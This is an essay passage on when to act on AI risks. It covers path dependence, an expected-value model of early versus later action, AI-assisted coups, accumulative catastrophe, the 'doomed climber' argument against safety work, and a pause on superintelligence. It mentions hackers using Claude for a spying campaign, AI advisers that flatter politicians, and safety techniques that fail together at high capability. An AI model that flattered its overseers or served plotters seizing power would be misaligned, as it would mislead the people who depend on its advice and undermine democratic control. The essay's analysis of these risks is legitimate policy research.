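Suppose a new safeguard takes five years to get from proposal to enforcement. If the danger is fifty years away, a government can spend forty-five years on other problems before it has to start, but if the danger is six years away, it can spend only one. If the Metaculus forecast of general AI in 2030 is right, governments have little time to deal with the two kinds of risk one after the other.

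If short forecasts are right, a special duty to living people also gives no reason to neglect the danger. Almost everyone a disaster in 2031 would harm is alive now, whereas many of the people one in 2090 would harm have not been born. The duty to the worst off may still favour people suffering now, but the poor would probably suffer in a catastrophe too.

Some dangers that were once predictions are now present harms. When *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023, an AI doing most of the work in a spying campaign was still a prediction. Hackers have since used Claude in that way, and the organisations they attacked are as identifiable as the victims on Gebru and colleagues' list. That list also includes the concentration of power, which Gebru and colleagues described as a present harm but people who fear AI-enabled coups describe as a future one.

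Expecting a danger soon doesn't make it certain or reveal how to prevent it, so the objections about tractability remain. A short timeline can even strengthen them, because a research programme that needs twenty years is of little use against a danger five years away. It also weakens the case for some work on present harms, such as a slow labour market reform that AI might overturn before it takes effect. Someone who expects another fifty years of gradual progress can still put present harms first, but that choice depends as much on the forecast as on the certainty of those harms.

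## Why the path to an outcome matters, and which risks can wait

The easiest time to reduce a danger may come decades before the danger does. In the 1850s the colonies of New South Wales and Victoria built their first railways with different distances between the rails. Either colony could then have matched the other by relaying a few miles of track, but neither did. The two networks met at the border town of Albury in 1883, and passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains there until 1962.

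*Path dependence* means that later options and outcomes depend on earlier choices. By 1883 both colonies had better engineers than in the 1850s and everyone could see the problem, but fixing it had become far more expensive. Anyone who leaves a problem to a future superintelligence is betting that the ability to fix it will grow faster than the difficulty of fixing it.

### Choices that are hard to take back

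In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that researchers on present harms and researchers on advanced AI are wrong to see their subjects as disconnected. People who worry about superintelligence have reason to care about today's research directions, policies and collaborations, because these could significantly affect the long run. People who work on privacy or biased software can use forecasts from researchers on advanced AI. Price quotes Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning that future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now".

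How much a later danger should matter now depends on how easily the decision that leads to it can be reversed. A government can rewrite a clumsy privacy rule next year. But if it lets one company's AI run its tax office, hospitals and army, it may be unable to dismiss the company ten years later because nobody else knows how to do the work.

MacAskill quantifies the general claim in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He uses variance to measure how much possible futures differ in how good they would be, and this variance falls as events rule possibilities out. He expects it to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. This is one philosopher's judgement that nobody could check, but it would be odd to accept it and still think that only alignment deserves work.

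Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an extreme case in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* takes the opposite view. It points out that distant civilisations independently developed writing, metallurgy and bureaucratic states, and takes this as a sign that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem and that societies adopt it whatever they choose. Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate human work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the historical pattern is real and gives good reason to doubt that anyone can keep a useful technology out of the world forever.

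The path to an outcome can matter even if the outcome is inevitable. Physicists would probably have discovered nuclear fission within a few years of 1938 whoever was working on it, but it mattered a great deal that Nazi Germany didn't build the first bomb. Similarly, even if superintelligence is inevitable, people may still influence who controls it and what safeguards exist when it arrives.

### When the opportunity closes before the help comes

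MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some problems to aligned superintelligence, but they describe several kinds of exception. The simplest is a challenge that arrives before aligned superintelligence does. An AI-assisted coup is one example, since plotters might need only intermediate AI. Damage to public debate may be another, because AI that can flood a country with persuasive falsehoods might well come before AI that can competently govern such systems.

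Sometimes people can postpone the challenge instead. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without widespread approval. Then, before anyone had claimed the stars, they could ask a superintelligence how to share them out.

Other challenges arrive late, but the rules that will govern them are already taking shape. Governments are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so the next could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids.

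Another reason to start early is that technology may speed up tenfold while people and institutions carry on at their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within a day.

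AI laws show how long the ordinary process takes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply two years later. An amendment has since postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The last of them will therefore start more than seven years after the proposal. Illinois has been quicker, but the law it enacted in July 2026 will not require annual independent audits of large AI developers until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If technology moved at ten times its usual speed, seventy years' worth of ordinary technical change would happen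 during seven years of lawmaking.

Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the country's first lockdowns. But it could send that money through existing agencies and banks. An agency has to hire and train inspectors before it can inspect an AI company.

Terms of office create another lag, because politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years. Many of the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken their posts well before then. A superintelligence might give voters excellent advice on whom to elect, but the winner of the last election might already control it.

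### A bargain that only works in ignorance

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think each country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything.

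This follows if the parties are *risk-averse*, meaning that each extra share of resources matters less to them than the one before. Suppose the value of a share s is its square root:

- A certain 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45.
- A 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20.

The certain share is worth more than twice as much. The weaker side would gain from any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 is 0.20.

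The favourite also gains from a guaranteed split. An 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80 to it, while a guaranteed 80% share is worth √0.8, or about 0.89. It would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, so any split that gives the weaker side between 4% and 36% leaves both sides better off than gambling.

But this range shrinks as the favourite grows more confident. Once its chance of winning exceeds about 89%, it prefers the gamble to a guaranteed 80%. At 95%, it won't offer even 10%. Anyone who wants an 80–20 bargain therefore has to make it before the race is nearly over, and a country that has already won has no selfish reason to share.

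The numbers depend on the square root, because a government that values a fifth of the world at exactly a fifth of the whole gains nothing from the bargain. A government convinced that only its own values are worth spreading may value it this way. The winner would also have to keep its word when nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible "in principle at least". In practice, each side might need to inspect the other's AI to check that it would honour the terms, and the two sides would have to develop those inspections before anybody won.

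The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost every American might now support rules that stop a small group from taking complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who would be in that group, its members will have a reason to oppose those rules.

### How present harms can feed later ones

Present harms can also make later disasters more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several ways this could happen without AI as general as a human mind. A *risk factor*, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord, is something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which probably wouldn't kill everyone but might lead countries to develop or use weapons that could.

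Recommendation systems on social media are a less dramatic case. To increase advertising revenue, they promote content that keeps people watching, which is often content that makes them angry. A polarised public elects politicians who refuse to compromise, and misinformed people may reject vaccines. If a virus far deadlier than COVID-19 then appears, a country may fail to contain it as a result.

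Another path starts with rivalry between states. If governments believe they are in a race over AI, developers may cut corners on safety and still be cutting them when someone builds a far more powerful system. The rivalry could also tempt states to develop biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the international convention against those weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. They also fear that AI surveillance could help a repressive government last indefinitely.

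These paths are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of them adds to the danger. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of causing a permanent collapse, and misinformation raises that to 2.2%. A campaign that halved the effect of misinformation would lower the chance by a tenth of a percentage point. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the campaign's cost. They also leave aside most of the ways AI could reduce these dangers, so we can't tell from their argument whether current AI makes the world less safe overall.

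Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that present harms could add up to a catastrophe without any single decisive event. On the usual *decisive* view, a superintelligence causes the disaster abruptly. On her *accumulative* view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

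The erosion could matter more than the trigger. Suppose a crisis becomes a catastrophe only if the emergency services, the banks and the government all fail to contain it, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. All three fail one time in a million. If each becomes twenty times as likely to fail, at 20%, all three fail one time in 125, which is 8,000 times as often. Real institutions depend on one another, so the original risk would be higher than one in a million and the increase smaller. But someone who assessed each institution separately would still underestimate how much the combined risk had grown.

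Humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but also that connections help people recover, since scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks and world output was back above its 2019 level in 2021. Her scenario makes a long global crisis believable, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. She allows for a weaker claim, that the result would be catastrophic but not existential, which is easier to defend.

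*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) identifies people's ability to notice and correct mistakes as perhaps the most important thing to protect. Hospitals and airlines can't eliminate every error, so they stay safe by preserving ways to report, dispute and learn from them. A country that ignores complaints about simple software, as the Netherlands did in the benefits scandal, will probably respond no better to complaints about an AI that nobody understands.

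### What early action is worth

A simple model can help decide which risks can wait. Let E be the expected loss from a danger if nobody acts. Early action removes a share r of that loss. Later action, with the help of better AI, would remove a larger share R, but it happens only with probability q. It might not happen because the danger strikes first, a hostile group controls the AI, or ministers ignore the AI's advice.

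Without early action, the expected loss is E × (1 − qR). With early action, it is E × (1 − r) × (1 − qR). The difference is what early action is worth:

E × r × (1 − qR)

Suppose a danger has a probability of 0.14 and would do 100 units of damage, so the expected loss, E, is 14. Early action would remove a tenth of the loss, and later action would remove nine tenths of what remains. If later action is certain to be available, early action is worth 14 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.14. If later action has only an even chance of being available, early action is worth 14 × 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.77, which is five and a half times as much.

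Waiting is right when early action costs more than it is worth, or when the money would do more good elsewhere. If early action costs 0.5 in the same units, it is worth taking when q is below about 0.71. The case for waiting gets stronger as q and R approach 1, and as early action becomes less effective.

The formula assumes that early action changes neither q nor the share of the remaining loss that later action removes. If that assumption is wrong, the formula could value early work too highly or not highly enough. If later AI would have solved the same part of the problem that people solved early, the early work is worth 0.70 when q is 0.5 and nothing when q is 1. If people instead solve the tenth of the problem that AI could never solve, for example by securing a treaty that countries will sign only beforehand, the early work is worth 1.4 whether or not help comes later.

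Early work can also increase q. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth 14 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.26, which is more than the 0.77 from tackling the danger directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to increase q. Researchers could collect the data an AI would need for a particular problem, so that useful help arrives a few months sooner. Governments could remove procurement rules that would stop officials from using the best systems in a crisis, and make sure more than a handful of people have access to those systems. Developers could decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or challenge him, since later systems may inherit the standard.

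### Four cases

The table applies the formula to four problems. E is 14 throughout, so the results show the effect of timing and do not rank the dangers. All the figures are illustrative.

| Problem | Early share (r) | Later share (R) | Chance of later help (q) | Worth of early action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Dangerous nanotechnology | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
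| AI-assisted coups | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| Lost human expertise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.91 |

Drug discovery is MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of work that can often wait. If AI will soon find drug candidates far faster than people can, extra manual searching now helps only until that AI arrives. But that help matters to people who are ill in the meantime. An AI that arrives in three years can't help a patient with two years to live, so q is zero for that patient.

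Testing drugs is also harder to postpone than searching for them. An AI might propose a thousand candidates in a day, but a five-year trial would still take five years. Even in the pandemic, American regulators did not hold a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the rules required at least fifteen days' public notice. If AI is about to produce many more candidates, now is a good time to build the capacity to test them.

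Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules, is a clearer example of a risk that can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to come late in the technological explosion, when people should already have strong AI to help them. Early work would probably achieve little anyway, because nobody knows what the dangerous machines would look like. MacAskill and Moorhouse still want a few people to become experts, because the technology could affect other challenges.

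Coups are close to the opposite. A superintelligence might be very good at designing constitutional safeguards, but after a successful coup it would take orders from the plotters. Before then, countries can, for example, spread data centres across several democracies and keep the best AI available to many parties. It is uncertain how much this would help, but in the table, early action against coups would be worth more than early action on nanotechnology even if it removed only 1% of the expected loss.

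Lost human expertise falls in between. The evidence that AI erodes skills is mixed, but replacing experts takes a long time. In the 2000s, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads needed more of a material called Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records, and nearly all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. It recovered the process, but only after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs.

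An AI tutor might greatly speed up such a recovery. But people who have let their knowledge lapse would have to trust the tutor, and they might need that knowledge to decide whether they should. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if humans stay in charge, they will make enormous decisions based partly on what they already know. Preserving some expertise is also fairly cheap. A hospital could have its doctors do some procedures without AI, and a software company could have its programmers make some repairs without it.

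### Wasted and misdirected work

Later AI labour might make almost any early research look trivial. An AI workforce equal to a million researchers could do as much work in 26 minutes as ten researchers of the same ability could do in five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect something like this, since they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's.

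This is a strong objection to spending the next five years writing papers that an AI could write. It is a weaker objection to training inspectors, negotiating treaties or electing trustworthy leaders, because thinking is only part of that work. A million AI diplomats could draft a perfect agreement within hours, but two presidents would still have to trust it enough to sign. The AIs would also have to do their 26 minutes of work before the danger arrives. If the danger comes a month before the AI workforce, only the ten people's modest results will be available.

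Early work can also aim at the wrong problem. Someone in 1925 who tried to prepare for the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. If there is a 40% chance that early work is useless, r falls from 0.1 to 0.06 in the model. Bad rules could make r negative, and path dependence would then keep those rules in place.

The Outer Space Treaty gives some support to both sides. It forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies, but its drafters didn't clearly settle whether a private company may own what it mines there. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its companies own what they mine, and lawyers still argue about whether this fits the treaty. But the treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and waiting for perfect foresight before agreeing to that ban would have been unwise.

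People can reduce the risk of misdirected work by choosing measures that help in many futures, or that expire unless renewed. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour general improvements in decision-making because these would also help with challenges nobody has thought of. Such improvements tend to be vaguer than a rule aimed at one danger, so it is harder to tell whether they work.

### The doomed climber

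Another objection is that safety work could make the eventual disaster worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones. They think AI safety work may have the same effect by preventing small failures until AI is powerful enough for a failure to be catastrophic.

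Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

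The argument applies only where safety allows the dangerous thing to become more powerful. It doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

One reply is that failure isn't certain. Suppose the chance of a failure is 10% this year and halves every year after that. The chance that no failure ever happens is then about 81%. Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of hope "Optimistic Optimism" and doubt that safety can improve so fast. Safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off-switches, and the last steps towards perfection are the hardest. Even if safety and danger stay roughly balanced, random fluctuations will sometimes put danger ahead. If the yearly chance of failure can't fall below some fixed level, failure eventually becomes almost certain. But that might take centuries, and the argument is much weaker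 if people have centuries of benefits first.

People could also try to limit the damage from a failure, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that this is even harder than preventing one, just as it is harder to undo a ripple in a pond than to make it. They add that such measures might make the timing of a failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows faster the longer failure is delayed. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years until failure. A failure in year 10 then causes damage of 100, while an equal chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date but an average damage of 125. They grant that some measures both prevent failure and limit its damage, as handles fixed to a rock face make a climber less likely to fall and provide something to grab during a fall.

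The weakest part of the argument is its focus on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Similarly, if people would go on building more powerful AI after a small disaster, preventing that disaster saves lives and has no downside. They reply that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that seemingly safe AI might attract more funding, which could bring the worst disaster sooner.

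So the argument depends on whether a small disaster would change what people do. Suppose the small one kills 10,000 people and the large one a million. Withholding safety measures then saves lives on average only if the small disaster is more likely to prevent the large one than the safety measures are, by more than one percentage point. That could be true, since people sometimes change course after a shock, but often they don't. In 1975, a partial meltdown at a reactor near Leningrad revealed dangerous flaws in its design. Soviet authorities kept the accident quiet, and operators of the same type of reactor at Chernobyl didn't fully learn about the flaws before the 1986 disaster there.

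People can also learn from failures much smaller than one that kills 10,000 people. Pilots report near misses, and airlines correct the cause before anyone dies. The kind of incident reporting that *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends could give AI developers a similar warning with very little harm.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) still identifies a real danger in some safety work. Some techniques may keep AI safe up to a certain level of ability and then fail, and several may fail for the same reason. A company that relied on them could build ever stronger systems without a safety failure until all its protections failed together. Researchers can reduce this risk by looking for protections that fail for different reasons and finding out where each one stops working before anyone builds past that point.

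### Pausing to keep options open

The climbing argument doesn't count against a pause in building more powerful AI, because a pause keeps the climber near the ground. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Dickens argues for a global moratorium on superintelligence because it would give people more time for alignment and every other problem at once. He thinks agreeing to stop would be easier than solving those problems one by one in a few years.

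The argument from path dependence is that people can end a pause but may be unable to undo superintelligence. In the model, a pause would raise q, the chance that help arrives in time. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 was worth 1.26 for one danger, so it would be worth 6.3 for five such dangers. Only an exceptionally effective project could match that by addressing a single danger.

A pause also delays the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 1,300 to make up for that. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone could easily believe that an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk by that much. But if the chance is one in 10,000, even eliminating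 the risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

One of Dickens's readers thought the other costs were even larger, arguing that humanity is heading for extinction from causes other than AI and that only new science and engineering can prevent it. The reader offered no evidence for this, but also raised the harder question of when best to pause. If the pause came too early, people would have to work on these problems without much help from AI. Another reader wanted to wait until AI can greatly speed up that work, and to take particular care that the pause didn't concentrate power. Waiting would make the extra time more productive, but people would have to recognise when AI is becoming most useful and stop at that point.

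Dickens thinks the best objection is that a pause may be politically impossible, and he isn't confident that campaigning for one is the best use of money. A commenter who lobbies American politicians reported winning over a member of Congress and two state legislators, which is encouraging but far short of a treaty with China. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* dismisses a proposal to limit AI to its 2010 capabilities, because the benefits of going further are so great that many developers would do so anyway. A pause that only careful developers observed would give the lead to careless ones. And if chip-makers kept producing chips during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended.

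A pause could also create path dependence. To enforce it, governments would need an authority that could inspect every large data centre in the world, and anyone who captured that authority could decide who gets to build superintelligence. Governments could limit the authority's power by having the agreement expire unless they renewed it every few years, but each renewal would give the country closest to superintelligence a chance to leave.
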